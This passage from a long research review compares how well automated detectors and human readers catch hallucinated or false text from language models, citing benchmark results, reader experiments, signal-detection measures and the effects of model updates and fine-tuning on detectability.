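| Task | o3-mini without examples | o3-mini with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Summarisation | 80.3% | 84.9% |
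| Business records to prose | 75.1% | 85.1% |

On RAGTruth, summaries were only slightly harder to judge than answers, by 1.3 points without examples and 0.5 with them. On HaluEval, most detectors did worst on summaries, often by a wide margin. In RAGTruth, the judge has the source for every task, and the same six models wrote both the true and the false texts. The small gap there suggests that the large gap in HaluEval is due more to how its texts were produced than to any general difficulty with summaries. However, the RAGTruth result comes from a single judge model, and the passages and articles differ in other ways besides the task.

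The prompt can affect accuracy more than the task does. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth summaries was 75.7%, 82.6% or 85.1%, depending on which of three prompts Tamber and colleagues used. With the lowest-scoring prompt, GPT-4o judged a list of separate claims rather than the whole summary.

### When annotators cannot agree

Some statements cannot be clearly labelled as supported or unsupported by their source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A model's summary said that he was the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will find the summary supported.

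Ding and colleagues made a separate category for such cases. A summary sentence is "out-dependent" when the document alone does not imply it but the document and knowledge about the world together do. A sentence is "ambiguous" if it has two readings with different labels. In one summary, a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests, but not the move, to 2007, so the label depends on whether "in 2007" describes the protests or the move.

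This scheme was applied to 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench documents, written by the original models and by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. A test that allows only "true" or "false" therefore needs a convention about outside knowledge to label about one sentence in eleven.

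Ding and colleagues also found errors in the original FaithBench labels. One article mentioned the Booker Prize's 46th year, and a summary gave the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators had marked the sentence as consistent, although a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year.

Removing the unclear sentences did not make detection easy. The table gives results for sentences that the annotators labelled as clearly faithful or unfaithful. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and recall.

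| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Faithful sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 6% |
| Lynx-70B, a trained detector | 66.1% | 38.7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | less than 1% |

Even GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. Its scores may be slightly too high, because it was one of five models that checked the human labels and flagged possible mistakes for the annotators to review. The web pages raised scores by only about a point, although the annotators had used the same pages.

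GPT-5 was more useful for finding sentences that need no further checking. When it had the web pages and accepted only sentences it considered explicitly supported, it accepted more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of the accepted sentences were hallucinated.

People also disagree more when sources are long and technical. In *UniSumEval*, Lee and colleagues had three annotators check each summary sentence for factual errors. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for everyday conversations and 0.42 for medical papers. The annotators also saw a language model's verdict and reasoning, which probably made them agree more than they would have on their own.

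### Natural and induced errors compared

HalluDial, a dataset of dialogue replies by Luo and colleagues, contains both unprompted and requested errors. Five models wrote 91,785 ordinary replies, of which 21,706 contained hallucinations, and GPT-4 wrote 36,714 false replies on request for the same conversations. The main results pool the two kinds of error, so they don't show which is harder to detect. Separate scores would not settle the question either, because GPT-4 wrote all the requested errors but none of the unprompted ones, and it also labelled the unprompted ones. Any difference in scores could therefore come from the choice of generator or the reliability of the labels, rather than from whether the errors were requested.

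Collections that contain only natural errors have a similar problem. In AuthenHallu, users chose what to ask, and different chatbots may have received different questions. The 60% error rate on mathematics could reflect the subject, the chatbots that answered or how readily annotators spot a wrong number. Researchers also choose generators that make enough errors to study. The natural test set in *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for mistakes in mathematical models written by language models, excludes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they made too few errors on its 484 problems.

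The clearest test of the same detectors on both planted and genuine errors uses peer reviews of scientific papers. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert false claims into human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicted it or did not support it. They trained detectors on altered ICLR reviews and tested them on altered NeurIPS reviews.

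Two experts also checked 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews against the papers and found errors in 20. The reviewers may have made these errors without a language model, so the test measures transfer to unplanted errors in general rather than to natural hallucinations as defined here.

The table compares the two tests. Half of the reviews in the altered test set appear to contain a planted error, and the false alarm rates for that set are estimates that assume this.

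| Detector | Planted errors caught | False alarms, planted test | Genuine errors caught | False alarms, genuine test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 61% | 35% | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | 13% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | 11% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 genuine errors, but with so few cases its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. It flagged 272 reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were correct, compared with 87% in the test with planted errors. Most of this drop occurred because genuine errors were rare, affecting 1.7% of the real reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without special training, found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about three reviews, a false alarm rate of 0.3%. It would be the better choice for anyone who can't check hundreds of flagged reviews by hand.

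Both trained detectors raised about twice as many false alarms on real reviews as in the planted test, while the prompted model raised slightly fewer. The trained detectors may have adapted to the sound reviews in their training data, where Lin and colleagues had kept only those that agreed with the conference's final assessment. In a separate check, a detector sometimes flagged reviewers who were quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing.

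The prompted Qwen3-32B caught far more of the genuine errors than of the planted ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. But genuine errors may not be easier to detect. Lin and colleagues knew where every planted error was, but they knew of a genuine error only if an expert had noticed it. Subtle errors that the experts overlooked count as correct text, so a detector is not penalized for missing them, and flagging them counts as a false alarm. The same bias affects any test set that relies on people to find genuine errors, and its size depends on how well people detect false text.

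## Experiments with human readers

People check language models' text under two different sets of conditions. *Annotators*, who label test sets, usually have a source or a reference answer. They may also search the web, take their time and settle disagreements with one another. *Readers* see only the text, as most users do, and quickly decide whether to believe it. FaithBench used annotators to compare summaries with the articles, and HaluEval used them to check ChatGPT's ordinary replies. Agreement among annotators indicates how clear the labels are, but not how many errors an ordinary user would catch.

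### Subtle and obvious errors in answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested 419 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers took 54 questions on uncontroversial subjects from TruthfulQA and had GPT-3.5-turbo write three answers to each: a true one, one with a "minor" hallucination and one with a "major" hallucination. Because the model tends to refuse requests for falsehoods, they presented the task to it as a game. In one example, the true answer gives a colour as white, the minor version gives it as pale violet, and the major version gives it as neon green and says that space agencies keep this secret.

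Each participant judged 18 answers, six of each kind, and spent about 43 seconds on each. They rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them saw, beside every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning | Judged correctly, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
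| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72.3% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 28.6% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 52.9% |

A judgment counted as correct if the participant rated a true answer 4 or 5, or a false answer 1 or 2. Someone choosing ratings at random would be right 40% of the time. Without the warning, participants were right on 25.3% of the minor hallucinations and 48.4% of the major ones, which Nahar and colleagues describe as near or below chance. With the warning, they were right on 31.8% and 57.4%.

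The average ratings show that participants could tell the three kinds of answer apart. Across both groups, they rated minor hallucinations 0.78 points below true answers and major ones 1.56 points below. Still, the average rating for a minor hallucination was 3.21, slightly on the "accurate" side of the scale. The below-chance scores understate participants' ability because an answer of "unsure" counted as wrong, and because anyone inclined to believe what they read will score below 40% on false answers and above it on true ones.

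Some of this success may have come from style. The minor version in the example adds the word "surprisingly", and the major version reads like a conspiracy theory. Readers may therefore do worse on natural errors.

Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor hallucinations and 34% of those with major ones. The warning led them to dislike false answers more often but had no significant effect on what they liked or shared.

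### Search results beside the answer

Readers may do better if they have evidence to check an answer against. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 560 people in *Catch Me if You Search*. They again used 54 TruthfulQA questions with answers that were true, contained minor hallucinations or contained major ones, but this time GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each wrote a third of the answers. Each participant judged nine answers, three of each kind.

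One group of 191 participants saw only the questions and answers. A second group of 192 also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 had to search for themselves, starting from a prefilled query they could change, and upload a screenshot of what they found. All participants rated the accuracy of each answer and their confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 5.

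| | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating: true | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy rating: minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy rating: major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence: true | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence: minor hallucination | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence: major hallucination | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

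Without search results, participants rated minor hallucinations 0.32 points below true answers. The gap was 0.62 points when they were given results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Both supplied results and participants' own searches lowered the ratings of false answers, but only their own searches raised the ratings of true ones.

The quality of the results does not explain that last difference, because about 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system presents evidence for its own answer, but accept evidence against that answer.

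Even with this evidence, the average rating of minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of 3. Some participants may have read the results carelessly. The results may also have answered the question without mentioning the detail that the model had altered.

Participants had some sense of which judgments were difficult, since every group was least confident about minor hallucinations. But confidence was a poor guide to skill, since people who said they enjoy demanding thinking were more confident about all three kinds of answer but gave lower accuracy ratings only to major hallucinations. Afterwards, both groups with search results had a lower opinion of the chatbot (3.3 out of 5) than the group without them (3.55).

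### False news written in different ways

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) provides the main evidence on whether the way a model produces false text affects how well readers detect it. Chen and Shu hired ten people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and required no experience. The evaluators read news items in random order and labelled each one "factual" or "nonfactual" based on their own impression.

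People wrote some of the items, which came from PolitiFact, a collection of political news stories with fact-checked labels. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) wrote the others in seven ways. The table gives the average share of items that the evaluators recognised as false.

| Method | What ChatGPT had to do | Recognised as false |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | – | 40.7% |
| Hallucinated news | Write a piece of news | 9.6% |
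| Totally arbitrary | Write any piece of misinformation | 21.8% |
| Partially arbitrary | Write misinformation of a given type on a given subject | 33.2% |
| Paraphrased | Reword a false story and keep its content | 38.4% |
| Rewritten | Make a false story more convincing, in a serious and calm style | 24.2% |
| Open-ended | Write a news item from a false sentence | 21.4% |
| Manipulated | Turn a true story into a false one with a given type of error | 34.3% |

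Hallucinated news is the only natural error in the table. ChatGPT made up details when writing news because it had no information about current events. Evaluators recognised fewer than one in ten of these items, probably because an invented date, address or quotation looks like a real one. They recognised a larger share of every kind of false story that ChatGPT wrote on instruction. The items also covered different subjects, so the difference may not be due only to whether the errors were natural or induced.

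The paraphrased, rewritten and open-ended items are easier to compare with the human-written ones because ChatGPT based them on false stories from the same collection. Paraphrasing lowered recognition by 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with ten evaluators, so machine wording alone seems to matter little. Recognition fell by 16.5 points when ChatGPT had to make the story more convincing (rewriting) and by 19.3 when it had to write a whole news item around the story (open-ended generation). Nine of the ten evaluators recognised fewer of the rewritten items than of the human-written ones, and all ten recognised fewer of the open-ended ones.

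Chen and Shu report that both larger drops are statistically significant, but their test accounts only for differences between evaluators, not for differences between the sampled stories (50 rewritten and 100 human-written). In the worst case, if all ten evaluators always gave the same verdict on a story, the 16.5-point drop would have a standard error of about 8 points. The drop would still be just over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

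#### The same stories judged by language models

Chen and Shu also had language models judge the items without worked examples. On hallucinated news, ChatGPT recognised none as false and GPT-4 recognised 10.0%, about the same as the human evaluators. The next table compares recognition rates for the PolitiFact stories and ChatGPT's versions of them.

| Version of the story | Human readers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with reasoning steps |
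|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% | 15.7% | 48.6% | 62.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 10.2% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Rewritten | 24.2% | 10.0% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Open-ended | 21.4% | 7.2% | 22.0% | 41.6% |

Chen and Shu conclude that GPT-4 can outperform people at detecting false stories written by a language model, and that people outperform ChatGPT. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning steps, its lead over people was clearest on the rewritten stories and almost disappeared on the open-ended ones. The models judged all 270 stories, while the human evaluators judged only samples, so small differences between their results mean little.

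To test the models as detectors, Chen and Shu also generated false stories with three sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. Most, but not all, machine-written versions were harder for the models to recognise as false than the originals. One exception was a collection of celebrity gossip, where GPT-4 without reasoning steps recognised 3.8% of the human-written stories and about 5% of ChatGPT's versions. The human evaluators judged only ChatGPT's items, so the experiment can't show whether people's success depends on which model wrote the text.

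### Trusting readers and discerning readers

Chen and Shu conclude that machine-written misinformation can be harder for people to detect. Every item in their experiment was false, and they measured only the share that evaluators called false. The results could therefore reflect how suspicious the evaluators were in general, rather than how well they could tell true from false. For example, someone who called everything false would score 100%.

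Consider two invented readers, Ada and Ben, who each judge 100 false stories and 100 true ones.

| Reader | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | Success by Chen and Shu's measure | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 24 | 2 | 24% | 61% |
| Ben | 41 | 35 | 41% | 53% |

Ben looks much better if only the false stories count. But he flags true stories nearly as often, so his flags carry little information, while 24 of Ada's 26 flags are correct. The measure d′ from signal detection theory, which compares the two flagging rates, captures this. Ada's d′ is z(0.24) − z(0.02), or 1.35, and Ben's is z(0.41) − z(0.35), or 0.16. A second measure, the criterion c, describes how reluctant a judge is to flag anything:

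c = −½ [z(share of false texts flagged) + z(share of true texts flagged)].

A judge who leans neither way has a c of 0. Ada's is 1.38 and Ben's is 0.31, so Ada is more trusting and more discerning. Neither measure could be calculated without their false alarms.

The 9.6% result for hallucinated news doesn't show that people can't recognise such errors, because the evaluators may have trusted most of what they read. The comparison between methods is stronger evidence, and it shows that rewriting made false stories more believable. The same people judged all the items in mixed order, so they had no reason to use a different threshold for each method.

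Rewriting may not have made true and false stories harder to tell apart, because a calm, serious style could make true stories more believable too. Suppose the evaluators would have flagged 20% of the true stories in their original wording and 9% after rewriting. With the measured rates for false stories, d′ would be 0.61 before rewriting and 0.64 after, so readers would tell true from false about as well as before but be more inclined to believe both. Researchers could test this directly by having ChatGPT rewrite the 145 true stories in the PolitiFact collection in the same way.

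The models' results have the same weakness. Reasoning steps raised GPT-4's success on the human-written stories from 48.6% to 62.6%, but GPT-4 may also have flagged more true stories as false.

In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a warning made readers slightly more discerning rather than equally doubtful of everything. Their ratings of true answers stayed the same, and the gap between their ratings of true answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points.

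Language models do not always respond to warnings this way. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), most attempts to make models less likely to believe misinformation changed c more than they changed discrimination. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, warnings and examples of misinformation shifted c by 0.34 to 0.38 but raised AUROC by less than 0.035. A plain warning raised AUROC more for Gemma-2-27B, by 0.061.

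### Dialogue replies

No experiment appears to have had human readers judge question answering, summarisation and dialogue under the same conditions. The closest recent evidence on dialogue and summaries comes from separate studies of health information.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a user described a health problem and a chatbot gave advice. An AI tool wrote all the exchanges, including five with deliberately inaccurate advice. Participants rated how much they agreed that the advice was accurate. The table totals their answers for each type of reply.

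| Type of reply | Called inaccurate | Neutral | Called accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate (5 replies) | 57.9% | 19.5% | 22.6% |
| Accurate (10 replies) | 13.6% | 11.2% | 75.2% |

These readers could tell accurate replies from inaccurate ones, with an AUROC of about 0.78 when the three answers are treated as levels of suspicion. They still accepted more than a fifth of the inaccurate replies.

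Participants rejected some of the five inaccurate replies far more often than others. About 77% rejected the one on heartburn, but only 42% rejected the ones on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision. Denecke and Gabarron suggest the opposite in their discussion, that false reassurance should be easier to notice for a well-known danger such as chest pain.

The wording may explain some of the variation. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, which is easy to doubt. The headache reply said the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration. Participants rejected 69% of the inaccurate advice in the three confident replies and 42% in the two tentative ones. But each reply was about a different health problem, so this comparison can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of subject.

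The AUROC of 0.78 is a rough figure. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician, and all participants saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have improved as they went along. Each exchange had only one question and one reply, so the experiment did not test whether readers notice when a chatbot contradicts an earlier reply.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 300 non-experts answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest by a language model. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants considered even the low-accuracy answers about as valid as the doctors' answers. This shows misplaced trust, but comparing a model's answers with doctors' answers does not measure how well readers can tell the model's good answers from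 its bad ones.

### Documents beside the original

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether readers notice errors in a summary when they also have the source. Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions beside a GPT-4o version, which was either correct or contained deliberate errors in important medical details, and then rated their trust in the AI-generated information. The incorrect versions had three errors each in the first experiment, with 338 students, and six in the second, with 563 Mechanical Turk workers.

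Both groups trusted correct versions more than incorrect ones. In the second experiment, the incorrect versions contained six errors and appeared next to the original, but a person with average reliance on AI trusted the correct versions only 0.20 points more on a five-point scale. This difference shrank by 0.46 points with each additional point on the five-point reliance scale. By these estimates, a person 0.44 points above average would trust both versions equally. Bolding key passages, including all six errors in the incorrect versions, had no measurable effect.

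These results suggest that having the source does little to help people who don't carefully compare it with the text. They don't show how many errors participants noticed, because Ahmed and colleagues asked about trust and didn't ask participants to find errors. Two of the four statements in the second trust scale were about AI tools in general, so a participant could have spotted all six errors and still agreed that such tools are usually trustworthy.

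### People and models judging the same answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well readers and an automated signal detected natural errors. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and got 55% and 50% right, respectively. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions and got 63% right. The researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of model confidence.

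The automated signal was the model's confidence in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to the reply "true". Readers saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

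The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers' estimates did. Readers generally overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations whose wording matched their confidence, so that explanations of low-confidence answers began by expressing doubt. With these explanations, readers overestimated the models less and came closer to matching them at separating right answers from wrong ones.

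The readers were at a disadvantage because the model's ordinary explanations leave out information that its probabilities contain. In Chen and Shu's experiment, by contrast, people and judge models both had only the text, and neither did well at detecting hallucinated news.

Model confidence is not a very accurate signal either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a review of earlier results, reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for it on realistic factual questions. In the review's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require discarding more than half of its correct answers. The readers of medical advice had an AUROC of 0.78, which is in the same range, but they judged deliberately bad advice, so this doesn't show that people detect natural errors as well as model confidence does.

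### How users say they notice errors

After the 2024 experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be hallucinated. About 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% mentioned logical errors, and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of language models. Among the 187 who used them, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of those people said they noticed the errors because the content was poor, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

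In the same survey, 38% said they always check a model's output, 51% said they sometimes do and 11% said they never do. Actual checking may be less common, because some participants who said they always checked described using summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on such output without verifying it.

These accounts can't establish which cues work. People can describe only the errors they noticed, and they may miss a wrong date that is plausible. One survey participant wrote that they had not noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected. A cue such as "I can't verify this" may also apply to many true statements, and neither group of researchers tested whether people who use it flag false text more often than true text.

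## Whether newer models' errors are harder to detect

Most of the false text in these experiments came from models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models might make subtler errors, or they might just make fewer. Detectors have changed too, and their scores vary widely. On the same English texts in HaluCheck, judge models scored from 54% to 85%.

### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a company updates both its chatbot and the detector that checks it. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

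| Text from | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| New chatbot | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The new chatbot's errors are harder for both detectors to find, but the new detector is better by enough to offset this. If the company tested only the old detector on the old chatbot's text and the new detector on the new chatbot's, it would get 0.80 both times and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. It can see both changes only by testing both detectors on both chatbots' text, which is called a crossed design.

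Both chatbots must also answer the same prompts because, as Belikova and Rykov argue, a detector's score depends partly on the test set. Even then, the chatbots will fail on different prompts. If the old chatbot fails on 300 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 100, the new one's errors may come mostly from the hardest prompts. It therefore helps to look separately at the prompts both got wrong.

A study cannot fully cross consistency methods, such as semantic entropy, with different generators. These methods query the generator again, so changing the generator also changes the detector's evidence.

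### Changing the generator and keeping the detector

Obeso and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a crossed design, but their models varied by size, not release date. They trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text from all five. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, and probes trained on larger models did better on text from every model. The researchers suggest that larger models write true statements that smaller ones lack the knowledge to verify, which would cause false alarms. The same could happen when an older detector checks text from a newer, more knowledgeable model, but the experiment did not test this.

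Other detectors performed about as well when the generator changed. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on peer reviews in which Qwen3-32B had inserted errors. When Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B inserted the errors instead, F1 changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average in one task and generally by no more than 0.05 in another. This is a milder test than replacing a chatbot, because people had written the rest of each review and all three models followed the same list of error types.

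Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested a detector on natural errors in RAGTruth, where six generators worked from the same sources. Their probe reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it processes a source, a question and a finished response, so the same detector can be used whichever model wrote the response. With Qwen2.5-14B as the observer, the probe's AUROC was 0.894 over all six generators. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02.

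These results suggest that a detector remains somewhat useful when the generator changes. But the six generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how well the probe would work on current models.

### Errors that a model repeats

How easily a detector finds an error depends partly on whether the model makes the same error every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tests this on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill in the words over many steps.

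Each model answered questions from three datasets, with each question asked three times. The researchers counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the correct one. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. For example, LLaDA said baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although he plays football. It gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed *The Mission*.

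The detector measured how much the three answers disagreed. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for separating varying errors from correct answers, but 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors, which is around chance or worse.

This comparison is circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then scored them by disagreement. The two measures had correlations of −0.94 to −1.00. They therefore kept the same groups but changed the detector. The gap between the groups shrank to 0.13–0.29 when the detector compared the words of the complete responses, and to 0.08–0.26 when it compared their meanings, but it remained for every model and dataset.

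Those measures still used the same three responses that defined the groups. For a stricter test, the researchers generated 18 LLaDA responses to each of 50 questions per dataset, then used half of the responses to group the errors and the other half to score them. The gap in meaning was 0.29 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 0.08 on HotpotQA, and 0.02 on PopQA, which asks for facts about named people and things. Repeated errors are probably harder for consistency methods to find, but the raw gap of 0.35 to 0.46 greatly overstates the difference.

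#### How the mix of errors changes the score

The proportion of repeated errors was 59–77% for LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but 16–30% for Dream. These proportions depend on what counts as a match. When the researchers required two answers to imply each other, the proportion for LLaDA on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%. Dream had the lowest proportion under both rules.

The type of error depends partly on the model, not just the question. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

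If g is the share of errors that are repeated, the overall AUROC is

g × (AUROC on repeated errors) + (1 − g) × (AUROC on varying errors).

On TriviaQA, the disagreement detector's overall AUROC was much lower for LLaDA than for Dream because LLaDA repeated more of its errors. LLaDA repeated 77.4% of its errors, and the detector scored 0.506 on those and 0.963 on the rest. Weighted by their shares, these scores give an overall AUROC of 0.61. Dream repeated 30.3% of its errors, and the detector scored 0.511 on those and 0.881 on the rest, which gives 0.77. The detector was about equally poor at finding both models' repeated errors and better at finding LLaDA's varying errors than Dream's.

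An update could have the same effect. Suppose an old model makes 50 repeated and 50 varying errors, and a detector scores 0.5 on the repeated errors and 0.9 on the varying ones, or 0.7 overall. A new version corrects 10 of the repeated errors and 40 of the varying ones. Four fifths of the remaining errors are repeated, so the overall score drops to 0.58, although no individual error has become harder to detect. Darshan and colleagues compared model families, not successive versions, so it is unknown whether updates usually shift the mix this way.

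#### Finding repeated errors with evidence

Repeated errors can be easy for a detector to find if it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. In a simple case, the model has to decide whether a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein.

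The researchers tested detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which was often confidently wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, and SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many repeated answers support the original, had 0.580. An entailment model that could compare the full profiles of both scientists reached 0.987. This shows that the errors were not inherently subtle, but it doesn't make the entailment model a better method, because that model had far more information.

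Some errors by newer models have little to do with missing facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 two separate questions about the deciding facts. The models had answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they chose wrongly, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The researchers did not run detectors on these models' answers.

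### Detection before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) is more controlled than comparing two separate releases. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on 2,500 questions from each of three datasets and tested seven detectors before and after. They used three methods that train only a small set of added parameters and, for comparison, also retrained all the parameters.

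The added-parameter methods improved accuracy by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and detection often improved more. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA before and after full retraining. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, and token entropy is its average uncertainty about each next token.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Answer probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
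| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.815 → 0.887 | 0.815 → 0.882 | 0.846 → 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.832 → 0.890 | 0.813 → 0.902 | 0.832 → 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.787 → 0.842 | 0.757 → 0.833 | 0.740 → 0.743 |

Semantic entropy and answer probability improved on all nine combinations of model and dataset. Token entropy improved on six and got worse on three. SelfCheckGPT had the largest gain, from 0.61 to 0.77, on Qwen2.5-3B's answers to SQuAD questions.

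The added-parameter fine-tuning did not clearly make the models' hidden states a better indicator of whether their answers were right. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states before and after the fine-tuning. For every model and method, the probes' scores rose on TriviaQA and fell on NQ-Open. The results on SQuAD were mixed.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues think detection improved because the answers became more uniform in form. Fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of the length of LLaMA's answers to NQ-Open questions from 5.0 tokens to about 1.8. To test whether shorter answers alone would help, they showed the original model examples of short answers. On TriviaQA, its answers became shorter but no more uniform, and detection with semantic entropy did not improve. On SQuAD, the same approach made the answers more uniform, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.715 to 0.767.

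This supports their explanation but does not prove it. The standard deviation appears to measure variation between questions, whereas semantic entropy depends on variation between repeated answers to the same question. More uniform answer lengths also did not always improve detection. One method reduced the spread of answer lengths on SQuAD from 4.7 to 3.3 tokens, but the AUROC of another consistency detector, degree of uncertainty, fell from 0.713 to 0.669.

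The improvement on TriviaQA holds at more than one sampling temperature. The next table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3.2-3B before fine-tuning and, in brackets, the range over the three added-parameter methods. Degree of uncertainty measures how close the sampled answers are in meaning, and predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the responses.

| Temperature | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Degree of uncertainty | Predictive entropy |
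|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.816 (0.852–0.876) | 0.842 (0.860–0.889) | 0.850 (0.860–0.892) | 0.779 (0.794–0.809) |
| 0.8 | 0.826 (0.851–0.882) | 0.862 (0.864–0.896) | 0.866 (0.883–0.891) | 0.782 (0.789–0.811) |
| 1.0 | 0.821 (0.874–0.882) | 0.874 (0.884–0.890) | 0.870 (0.874–0.878) | 0.782 (0.809–0.822) |

Every fine-tuned model scored higher than the original at the same temperature. Some differences were only a few thousandths, too small to distinguish from variation between runs, but the semantic entropy score rose by at least 0.025 each time.

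The study is one example of an update that made errors easier to detect. It covers short answers from small models trained to answer the same kind of question that the test used. A new release of a general chatbot involves much more training, for many purposes.

### Training a model on human approval

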